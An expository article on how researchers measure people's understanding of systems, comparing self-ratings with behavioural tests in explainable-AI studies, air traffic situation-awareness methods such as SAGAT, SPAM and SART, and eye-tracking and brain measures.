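# Behavioural measures and self-report in evaluating how well people understand a system

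## What counts as understanding a system, and how it is measured

People who work with a machine need some grasp of what it is doing, whether they are air traffic controllers at a radar display, nurses reading a monitor, or managers who receive a ranking of job applicants from an artificial intelligence (AI) program. Researchers who evaluate such systems try to measure users' understanding in two broad ways. In self-report, people rate or state how well they understand the system, how confident or satisfied they are, or which version they prefer. Behavioural measures are scores based on what people do, such as their right answers, decisions, response times or eye movements. Many papers call self-report "subjective" and behavioural measures "objective".

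Behavioural measures and self-report can give conflicting results for the same person. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve had a coloured overlay marking the part that supposedly drove the decision. Such overlays are common in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. In the group with the least accurate overlays, 37% agreed afterwards that they understood how the AI worked, but nobody in the group had predicted more than 15 of the 20 outputs correctly. The group averaged 10.5 correct predictions, compared with 10 expected from random guessing, and its scores varied about as much as guessing would produce.

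Which of the two findings deserves belief depends on what "understanding" is supposed to mean.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities a person has in relation to a system. They sort these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with a program that ranks job applicants.

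| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The manager sees that April is ranked 10th | Most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing (spotting errors) | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | People choose between equally accurate programs that rely on different strategies |
| Predicting | A job consultant foresees that April will rank well | People work out the output for a new input |
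| Intervening | April adds information that she knows to be influential | People name the values that must change to alter an output |
| Explaining | Someone describes which features led to the ranking, and how | People find the source of a program's failures |
| Designing | A developer specifies a fair and accurate system from its parts | Hardly ever tested |

Many evaluations also measure how well people decide with the system's help. A manager decides well by following the ranking when it is sound and overruling it when it is not. Speith and colleagues would count good decisions among the goals that understanding serves. Being able to predict the rankings does not ensure good decisions, because a manager could foresee every ranking and still not know which ones to reject.

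No single ability amounts to understanding a system, because people can have one without another. Anyone can see that a program has gone wrong when it labels a photograph of a person as a gorilla, even if they can't predict its next output. Someone who watches a system's inputs and outputs for long enough can learn to predict what it will do without knowing how it works inside. Intervening requires working backwards from a desired output to the change that would produce it. A skilled operator may be unable to explain the system in words, and an engineer who can explain a hiring program may know too little about hiring to tell whether a given ranking is reasonable.

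The curve-sorting experiment shows such a split. Among participants whose overlays were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs. Only 12 of those 23 named the pattern that decided the class, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because the shape of a curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two. Even so, a study using only the prediction test would have reported a different number of people who understood than a study using only the written question.

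Philosophers have objected to the abilities account because a person might understand but be unable to show it because they cannot speak or move, or might show the ability without understanding, by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues reply that they offer a working concept for research, not an ultimate definition of understanding. They add that careful testing reveals parroting and guessing, for example by asking people to put the explanation in other words or make predictions across a range of altered cases. The general idea also has support outside XAI. Sullivan (2018) reports considerable agreement among epistemologists that understanding why something is so consists of abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, though she denies that this makes understanding a practical skill.

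On this account, a self-report cannot establish understanding. Speith and colleagues would exclude self-reports from evaluations because they do not separate the feeling of understanding from the abilities. That conclusion follows partly from the definition of understanding as a set of abilities, since a person's opinion of their own abilities is at best evidence of them. How good that evidence is remains an empirical question, and the answer could differ between settings.

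### Direct and indirect measures

Self-report and behavioural measures can each be direct or indirect. A direct measure assesses a person's understanding itself. With an indirect measure, researchers infer understanding from something that tends to accompany it or result from it. The table gives an example of each of the four types for a nurse using a patient monitor.

| | Self-report | Behavioural measure |
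|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The nurse rates the statement "I understand what this monitor shows" from 1 to 7 | The nurse says whether the patient's oxygen level is rising or falling, and the researcher checks the answer |
| **Indirect** | The nurse rates her satisfaction with the monitor | The researcher records where the nurse looks, or how soon she responds to a change |

A supervisor's rating of the nurse fits neither column. It is an opinion, but not the nurse's opinion of herself.

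The format of an instrument does not determine whether it is a behavioural measure or self-report. A quiz on paper is a behavioural measure because the researcher scores it against an answer key. A rating on a touch screen is self-report, however precisely the software logs it, but the time the person took to tap it is a behavioural measure. Free-text answers can be either. When Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used, they scored the replies against the true rule, so the question was a behavioural test. This kind of scoring still needs human judgement. Two coders, working separately, agreed on 173 of the 200 replies and settled the other 27 by discussion.

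### The vocabulary of measurement

An invented example can explain most of the terms. A bank's program approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is more than three times their debts. A clerk who does not know the rule studies some of its past decisions and then takes a test of 20 cases.

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that match the key. A clerk who gets 14 of 20 right has an accuracy of 0.70. The **chance level** is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 0.50 if the program approves half the cases. Someone who guesses throughout will still get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so one such score is weak evidence of understanding. The chance level depends on the test. With four equally common outcomes it falls to 0.25, and if the program approves 16 of the 20 cases, anyone who always answers "approve" scores 0.80. **Latency** is the time a person takes to respond.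 Two clerks may both score 0.90 while one takes 3 seconds a case and the other takes 8, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone. Latency has to be interpreted together with accuracy, since a careless guesser is also quick.

In **forward simulation**, people predict the output for a given input, such as whether the program will approve an applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 20,000. It will not, because three times the debts is 60,000. In **counterfactual simulation**, people see a case with its output and say what would happen if the input were different. For example, the same applicant would have got the loan with debts of 15,000. A clerk who has only noticed that high earners tend to succeed could get many forward questions right, but would have no reason to expect lower debts to change the outcome.

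Both tests are usually **proxy tasks**, simplified tasks that stand in for the work the system is meant to support. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that some used invented worlds, in which programs recommend medicines or recipes for aliens. Such tasks suit lay participants and let researchers control for prior knowledge, but the results may not carry over to real applications. For example, a new display could raise clerks' prediction scores from 0.60 to 0.80 while they still approve one bad loan in ten.

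Four further terms describe the quality of a measure.

- **Validity** is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. If clerks can answer 8 of 10 quiz questions by reading figures off the screen, a score of 8 may show good eyesight and no grasp of the rule.
- **Sensitivity** is how often a measure detects a difference that is there. If one display really is better and the quiz reveals this in 8 experiments out of 10, its sensitivity is 80%.
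- **Reliability** is how consistently a measure ranks the same people when researchers repeat it or split it in half. Three clerks who score 9, 6 and 3 on the odd-numbered questions and 8, 6 and 4 on the even-numbered ones keep their order, which is a good sign.
- **Calibration** is the match between confidence and success. A clerk who is 90% sure of every answer and gets 12 of 20 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration needs a self-report and a behavioural score from the same person.

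Studies usually compare self-report with behaviour using a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Of 100 people who rate their understanding in the top half of a large group, about 50 will also score in the top half on the test if the correlation is 0, about 56 if it is 0.2, and about 70 if it is 0.6, provided both measures follow a bell curve. Self-ratings with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore almost useless for identifying who understands the system, and those with a correlation of 0.6 would still put about three people in ten in the wrong half.

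Baer and colleagues had participants rate five statements about the explanations, including one about understanding. Averaged across the groups, the five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with prediction accuracy at only 0.24 or less. The high correlations among the ratings show only that they have something in common, which could as easily be general contentment as understanding.

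### Why people misjudge what they know

The general case against self-report is much older than explainable AI. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and virtually all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions that included naming a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, for instance that their mothers used Tide.

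Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they infer what would plausibly have caused them, much as a bystander would, rather than observing the causes through introspection. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts in a job applicant's file, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women read the file, judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each fact had influenced them. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. The readers were accurate only where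 the outsiders were too, so having made the judgements themselves gave them no advantage.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have since objected to the statistical tests in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and argued that its data show some access to mental processes. The experiments also dealt with people's explanations of why they made a judgement, whereas people rating their understanding estimate how much they know. Applying the results to these ratings means assuming that people base them on plausible cues too, such as a tidy explanation or a session that went smoothly. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know a good deal about their own sensations, evaluations and plans. By that standard, people can report fairly safely that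 they prefer a graph, but not that it helped them decide.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how accurately people rate their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They also rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after participants tried to explain the items, a result known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts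 and in children.

It is less certain why the first rating runs high. People may answer an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants operating instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People who give a high rating may then be honestly reporting that they can use the device. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Since both ratings are self-reports, the drop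 does not by itself show that the later one is accurate.

The best-known defence of verbal evidence, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information in current use. People who think aloud during a task report directly from that memory. People questioned at the end of a long session must rely on patchy recollection, and if they are asked about something they never attended to, they can only infer an answer. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no memory of being swayed by position, so they could only infer their reasons when asked.

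The model also accounts for people who can do a task but cannot state its rule. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments from 1932 in which 20–25% of the descriptions given by successful learners of a concept were defective. These learners may have had no complete rule to report because they sorted new cases by remembered examples or by features that usually accompanied the concept. The same may be true of some people who predicted accurately in the curve-sorting experiment. Failure to state a rule is therefore weaker evidence of poor understanding than a wrong prediction. What people say can still be informative when the question is specific and comes straight after the event, but it needs checking even then. Later tests of reports made after a task found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they covered.

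None of this justifies relying on people's bare ratings of their own understanding. Ericsson and Simon point out that no researcher would ask people just to raise a hand when they had solved a problem, however trustworthy those people were. The researcher would ask for the solution, because being able to state it is the best evidence of having found it.

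## Pilots and air traffic controllers: test answers, answer times and self-ratings

Pilots and air traffic controllers have to understand situations that change quickly. Researchers call this understanding **situation awareness**, and controllers call it "the picture". The most widely used definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A controller might perceive that two aircraft are flying at 31,000 and 33,000 feet, comprehend that the gap between them is safe, and project that another pair will reach the same crossing at the same moment. Endsley's levels resemble Speith and colleagues' abilities of recognising, assessing and predicting, but they concern the current situation more than how a machine works.

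In Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings objected that situation awareness cannot be measured because it is an abstraction. He accepted, however, that researchers can measure what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation. He also separated the awareness that the available information makes possible from the awareness an operator actually has. A pilot unaware of a falling fuel level would give the same wrong answer on a test whether the gauge was hard to read, nobody had taught the pilot when to check it, or the cockpit had no gauge.

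### One traffic scenario, three measures

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried three measures on 12 air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in the field. Each instructor handled three 30-minute simulations of similar difficulty, with a different measure in each. One question about the present was "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" One about the future was "Will DAL423 and FDX279 be traffic for each other, yes or no?", meaning that the two aircraft would come close enough to need the controller's attention.

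Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (**SAGAT**) relies on memory. The simulation freezes at a moment the controller cannot predict, and the displays go blank or the controller turns away from them. The controller answers questions about the traffic, researchers score the responses against an answer key, and the simulation resumes. In the version Durso and colleagues used, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned to the laptop and pressed a key to answer a single question.

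**SPAM**, the Situation Present Assessment Method from Durso's group, questions controllers while the traffic keeps moving and the screen stays visible. The controller's phone rings, and the controller picks it up when the work allows. A researcher reads out a question and times how long the controller takes to answer. This latency is the main score. Durso and colleagues reason that a controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign, but does need to know where to find it.

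**SART**, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is a rating questionnaire. People usually fill it in after the run, although Durso and colleagues froze the simulation to collect the ratings. It covers how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person had to give, and how well the person understood what was going on. The usual formula is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

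Someone who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 6 therefore scores 5.

The table shows how three invented controllers might do. Ana knows the whole traffic situation from memory. Ben has not memorised the altitudes but knows where they are on the screen. Carl has not noticed that DAL423 and FDX279 will meet.

| | SAGAT | SPAM | SART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Both answers right | Both right, in 1.5 and 2 seconds | 5 − (6 − 6) = 5 |
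| Ben | Altitude wrong, conflict right | Both right, in 2.5 and 2 seconds | 5 − (5 − 5) = 5 |
| Carl | Altitude right, conflict wrong | Both right, in 1.5 and 8 seconds | 6 − (2 − 4) = 8 |

SAGAT detects Carl's mistake, but Ben also loses marks for forgetting a number he could have read at a glance. Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them. With SPAM, Carl finds the right answer by searching the screen, so only his answer time of 8 seconds shows that he did not already know it. The question has also alerted him to the conflict. Carl ranks first on SART. His session felt easy partly because he had missed the problem, and he could not allow for it when rating himself.

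Two questions are far too few for a real test. Durso and colleagues asked six two-choice questions per simulation, and even then someone guessing every answer would get five or six right about 11% of the time.

### Why self-ratings and test answers disagree

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Human Factors*, provides the broadest evidence on how these methods compare. It combined 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. All its evidence on the validity of self-ratings came from Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which compared ratings with SAGAT and SPAM scores. A few studies in that meta-analysis found moderate correlations between SART ratings and the test scores, but most found no significant correlation. Two other rating scales gave mixed results. A scale for low-event tasks correlated with SAGAT, but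 only one study, in a train-driving simulator, had tested this.

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory is an adaptation of SAGAT for nuclear power plants. Endsley found no correlation between its scores and self-ratings on SART. Although SART is the most popular self-rating of situation awareness, none of the 14 reviews reported evidence that it is reliable.

Endsley argues that the ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. In some studies, self-rated awareness rose with confidence, and SART scores rose with ratings of workload. The link with workload is odd, because SART's formula subtracts demand. Perhaps people who are working hard also report giving the task more attention, which raises the score. Results can also affect the ratings, because someone whose run went well may conclude that they knew what was happening, even if they were lucky.

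One study in Endsley's meta-analysis tested the confidence explanation more directly, using QUASA, a method in which people answer questions about the situation and say how sure they are of each answer. People who rated their own awareness higher on SART tended to be more confident in their answers but less accurate.

Workload would be a poor stand-in for awareness even if people reported it perfectly. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but for 30% of the participants, neither workload measure correlated with awareness.

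Endsley blames SART for the lack of correlation, but unreliable SAGAT scores would also weaken any correlation. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which SAGAT's internal consistency, or how closely answers to different questions rise and fall together, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A self-rating questionnaire used with nursing students scored 0.76. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.76, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.27, and a study of 24 people would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

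So self-ratings may contain a little information about awareness, despite a run of non-significant results. The QUASA result is stronger evidence against them because the ratings moved in the wrong direction, but it comes from a single study.

### How well the tests detect differences

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2021, Endsley counted how often SAGAT and SPAM detected a difference that researchers had reason to expect, such as one between experts and novices or between two display designs. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64% of the studies that used it. Many of the SAGAT studies departed from the method by asking questions only at the end, freezing the simulation just once or twice, or merging all answers into one score. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the difference 94% of the time.

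Some of that rise may come from larger samples rather than better technique, because studies in the group of 64 also had to have enough participants, and larger studies detect more differences whatever they measure. Sensitivity also doesn't account for false alarms. The intended method allows researchers to analyse each question separately. If a new display changes nothing, ten independent questions tested at the usual 5% level will still produce at least one significant difference 40% of the time. Even so, researchers have rigorously checked whether SAGAT scores change when awareness should, which Moens and colleagues found nobody had done for most of the 38 tools.

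### Whether the questions disturb the work

In Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, even though it repeatedly stops the task, while 6 of 15 studies of SPAM found such harm. A likely reason is that a SAGAT freeze stops the traffic as well as the controller, while SPAM adds a second task as the first continues. Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008), in *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques*, likewise found that performance on a simple air traffic task declined when they asked questions during it. However, a study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

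Questions can also change what people pay attention to. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 psychology students who had never controlled air traffic. During a 16-minute simulation, a researcher phoned them every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions. Some groups heard only one kind of question, about perception, comprehension or projection. Another group heard all three kinds, and a control group heard none. The questions affected how students handled the traffic, and the effect depended on the kind of question. In a second simulation, everyone heard all three kinds, and only the students who had been asked about the future kept using the strategy they had developed. Beginners who get 21 questions in about 15 minutes may be unusually easy to influence this way, and some earlier studies that took expertise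 into account found no interference.

The finding that SAGAT does not harm performance leaves open whether it alters awareness. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation may disturb the awareness researchers want to measure, and that a question can prompt people to recall something they were not using. Moens and colleagues regard this as unresolved. They also point out that SAGAT is impractical wherever a pause would be dangerous, which rules out most live operations, including the control of real air traffic.

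SART avoids these problems if people fill it in after the work is over, but a single rating cannot show when during the task someone lost track of the situation.

### What an answer time means

SPAM uses answer times because accuracy reveals little when the screen is visible. Given enough time, almost any controller can look up which aircraft is lower. Researchers therefore take fast answers as a sign of good awareness, assuming that people answer fastest when they have the information in mind, a little more slowly when they know where to look, and slowest when they have to search.

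Pierce and colleagues found that answer time predicted performance better than accuracy did. Strybel, Vu and colleagues had pilots manage their own distance from other aircraft in a simulated approach to Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Answer time predicted how much the pilots' airspeed varied in the runs with SPAM, and accuracy predicted it in the runs with SAGAT.

A fast answer may be a guess. People can usually answer faster if they accept more errors, which psychologists call the **speed–accuracy trade-off**. Suppose two controllers each answer 100 two-choice questions. Dana takes 3.5 seconds on every question and gets 95 right, while Eli averages 2 seconds and gets 70 right. Eli may know only 40 of the answers and guess the other 60, getting half of those right by luck. If he takes 3.5 seconds when he knows the answer and 1 second when he guesses, he averages 2 seconds even though he is no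 faster than Dana on the questions he understands.

Researchers often try to solve this by timing only the correct answers, but lucky guesses limit how much this helps. Eli's 70 correct answers include 30 lucky guesses, so his average on them is about 2.4 seconds, still well below Dana's. Comparing answer times only between groups with similar accuracy is safer. Instructions also matter, because people told to be quick accept more errors than people told to be careful. In the experiment with psychology students, the researchers told participants that accuracy mattered more than speed.

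A controller may also answer faster only because they are in a lull and not talking to a pilot. Endsley found that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so it is hard to tell whether a slow group is less aware or just busier. SPAM's designers tried to separate workload from awareness by letting the phone ring before the question. The time taken to pick up the phone is supposed to reflect workload, and the time from question to answer is supposed to reflect awareness. But someone who has picked up the phone may still be busy, so the separation is imperfect.

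Letting people postpone a question creates a further bias, because they can choose when researchers measure them. For example, a controller might be busy half the time, and answer in 5 seconds when busy and 2 seconds when quiet. Questions answered at random moments would give an average of 3.5 seconds, but if the controller postponed every question until a quiet period, the average would be 2 seconds. If a better display cut the busy-period answer time from 5 seconds to 3, the true average would fall from 3.5 seconds to 2.5, but the recorded average would stay at 2. Researchers would miss an improvement at the times when awareness matters most. Recording how long people postponed each question would reveal the problem but not correct it. Forcing people to answer at once would remove the bias but disturb their work more.

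### Awareness scores and the quality of the work

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis concluded that SAGAT and SPAM, both tests of awareness, predict how well people do their jobs. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues challenged its method in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), which appeared before the meta-analysis's print date. Endsley gave a study the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was significant, however many others were not. Endsley's average correlations also excluded every result that was not at least close to significant.

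This procedure inflates the average because a small study can reach significance only with a large correlation. With 24 participants, the median in the papers Bakdash and colleagues examined, a correlation must be at least about 0.34 to pass the one-sided 5% test. Discarding the correlations that fail leaves mostly high ones, even if the true correlation is low. The scoring system is also lenient, because one significant correlation is enough for full marks. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant, but a study of that size that reports three independent correlations has about a 79% chance that at least one will be significant.

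Bakdash and colleagues collected all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers. Filtering by significance discarded 124 of these, just over half. Endsley's filtered results averaged 0.46, whereas all 241 averaged 0.29. By the earlier yardstick, a correlation of 0.46 means that 65 of every 100 people with above-average awareness would perform above average. That number would be 59 for a correlation of 0.29, and 50 if awareness and performance were unrelated.

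Endsley selected the pairs of awareness and performance measures that had turned out significant, reasoning that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but it would only justify choosing the relevant pairs before looking at the results. Bakdash and colleagues' figure of 0.29 may itself be too high, because they could include only results that papers reported in detail, and authors often give few details of non-significant results.

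In a larger 2021 meta-analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors examined 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform no better, or even slightly worse. They warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate and positive.

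In the study by Durso and colleagues, an expert counted the control actions each controller still had to carry out at the end of a simulation, with fewer meaning more efficient work. Controllers who answered questions about the future well had fewer actions left, while those who answered questions about the present well had more. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers concentrated on the current traffic at the expense of planning ahead. The finding is tentative because the study had only 12 controllers and used a lenient threshold for including predictors. If it is right, a total score combining both kinds of question would have mixed two opposite effects and might have shown no relationship with efficiency.

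SAGAT can still be a good test of awareness despite its weak link with performance, because performance also depends on skill, equipment and luck. In sport, where SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, it depends on physical ability too. A researcher who shows that a new display raises awareness scores therefore still has to measure separately whether it makes flying safer.

### The qualified case for SAGAT

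Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, provided that researchers follow the published procedure. The simulation should run for at least three minutes before the first of two or three freezes, which should come at random times, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes, with the displays hidden and about 10 to 15 questions covering all three levels. Participants need three to five practice runs first, and researchers should not combine scores across levels or freezes. By these standards, the single-question freezes in the study by Durso and colleagues were a weak version of SAGAT.

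The evidence for the recommendation is narrow. The main support for SAGAT's validity comes from two meta-analyses by Endsley, who invented the method, though these draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. SAGAT also closely fits Endsley's three-level definition, and researchers often judge other tools against SAGAT or that definition, which gives SAGAT an advantage. Some of those tools measure only part of what the definition covers. Eye tracking, for example, mainly shows what people perceive.

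SAGAT also depends on judgement, even though its answers are scored as right or wrong. Experts have to write new questions for each scenario, and if they ask about trivial details, the scores will be precise but measure the wrong thing. Moens and colleagues suspect that published studies use better questions than everyday evaluations do, which would make the method look more sensitive than it is in ordinary use. They ask researchers to publish their questions so that others can check them.

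They still consider self-ratings useful as a measure of confidence. Operators who overestimate their awareness may monitor an automated system too loosely and respond badly when it fails. Detecting this overconfidence requires checking their calibration, as QUASA does. SAGAT alone would show that Carl had missed the conflict, but not whether he was unsure and about to check the screen again or certain that nothing was wrong.

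## Eye movements as evidence of understanding

An eye tracker films the eyes, from below a screen or from inside a pair of glasses, and calculates many times a second where the person is looking. This neither stops the task, as SAGAT must, nor adds to it, as SPAM does.

### What an eye tracker records

When people read, their eyes rest on one point, in a **fixation**, then jump to the next, in a **saccade**. About 10–15% of a reader's saccades are **regressions**, which go back to earlier text (Mézière, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Using Eye Movements From a "Read-Only" Task to Predict Text Comprehension*). Researchers also mark out areas of interest, such as a chart or a paragraph, and add up the time people spend looking at each one, its **dwell time**. Most trackers also measure pupil size, which changes with mental effort and with the light in the room.

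Suppose a bank clerk checks an application by looking at the applicant's income for 0.3 seconds, the debts for 0.5 seconds, and the income again for 0.4 seconds. An eye tracker records three fixations, two saccades and a dwell time of 0.7 seconds on the income. These behavioural measures are indirect. There is no established correct time for a clerk to look at a number, so researchers have to infer what the looking means.

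Researchers usually treat the time someone spends looking at a word as a measure of how much mental work it took. This inference follows from two assumptions in Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's *A Theory of Reading* (1980). The first is that readers interpret each word as soon as they see it. The second, known as the **eye–mind assumption**, is that their eyes stay on a word for as long as they are processing it. Critics soon objected that the analysis mixed up the work of seeing a word with the work of understanding it.

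### Why a long look is ambiguous

Even if the eye–mind assumption is right, the length of a fixation does not show what kind of thinking the reader is doing. Suppose a woman reads an AI program's explanation for refusing her a loan, and her eyes rest for almost a second on the phrase "debt-to-income ratio". The tracker would record the same fixation whether she was interested because she had not known her debts mattered so much, or struggling because she had never met the term. It would also record the same fixation if she had stopped reading and was wondering how to pay the rent, in which case the assumption fails.

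*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* puts absent-minded reading at around 20–40% of reading time. In the studies that *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader* describes, people whose minds wandered made fewer but longer fixations, looked back less often and understood the text poorly. A researcher who took long fixations as a sign of careful thought would overestimate how well these readers understood the text. The pattern over a whole page is more informative than any single fixation, because readers slow down less for rare words when their minds wander.

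People can also look straight at something and not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that other studies of this kind have instead used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

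### How eye measures compare with awareness tests

Two of the 14 reviews that Moens and colleagues combined focused on physiological measures such as eye movements. One, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), found ten studies that compared eye measures with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four of the ten found a significant correlation between SAGAT scores and at least one eye measure.

"At least one" is as lenient a criterion here as in Endsley's scoring of predictiveness. With five independent eye measures per study, about two of the ten studies would meet it by chance even if gaze had no relation to awareness. Gaze may still be informative despite the six negative results, because small studies often miss real correlations. Three of five studies found a correlation between eye measures and SART, but SART is a poor guide to awareness.

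Zhang and colleagues found that awareness correlated positively with the number and rate of fixations and with dwell time, which people can control. They found no positive correlation with blinking or pupil size, which are mostly involuntary. The other review, by Arias-Portela and colleagues (2024), linked pupil size to awareness in drivers, but it did not report how the studies had measured awareness. Moens and colleagues judged the review by Zhang and colleagues to be more rigorous.

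Gaze mainly captures perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. Carl, the invented controller who missed a coming conflict, might have looked at both aircraft several times without working out that they would meet. Eye measures also vary with workload, emotion, the task, and a person's age and eye colour. They are less reliable outside the laboratory, where the light keeps changing. None of the reviews reported a reliability figure for eye measures.

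In studies where eye measures did not correlate with a direct test of awareness, they still correlated with performance ratings more strongly than the test did. Looking in the right places may help people do a job well in ways that asking them about the situation does not reveal.

### Brain measures

Researchers have also looked for signs of awareness in the heart and the brain. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley (2025), tested two brain measures against SAGAT: electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Participants did several jobs at once on a computer, at three levels of difficulty, and then had a session in which they only monitored the automation. The team collected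 usable EEG data from 29 people and fNIRS data from 24, including 18 people who provided both.

An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. Controlling for workload matters because workload is the usual alternative explanation for a physiological signal. The fNIRS measures did not correlate with awareness.

People scored about half as well on SAGAT when they only monitored as when they worked actively, and EEG measures distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy. Whether that accuracy is impressive depends on the proportion of active to monitoring sessions in the test. If there were three active sessions for every monitoring session, a program that always answered "active" would be right 75% of the time. The engagement result is more promising, but it comes from fewer than 30 people and one laboratory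 task.

### Predicting answers from eye movements

If gaze showed comprehension, a program should be able to predict from eye movements whether a reader will answer a question about a text correctly. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a standard comparison of programs that attempt this and similar predictions. Its largest set of ordinary reading data covers 180 people and 9,718 passage readings, each followed by a question. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50.

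In the EyeBench results, programs that used only eye movements or reading speed scored between 0.50 and 0.53. A program that used only the text scored 0.61, presumably because some passages and questions are harder than others. The best program that combined text and gaze scored 0.63. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program that adds the length and rarity of each word to the gaze data. It scored 0.53 on new texts and 0.55 on new readers. A score of 0.55 means that, given one correct and one incorrect answer, the program would pick out the correct one 55 times in 100.

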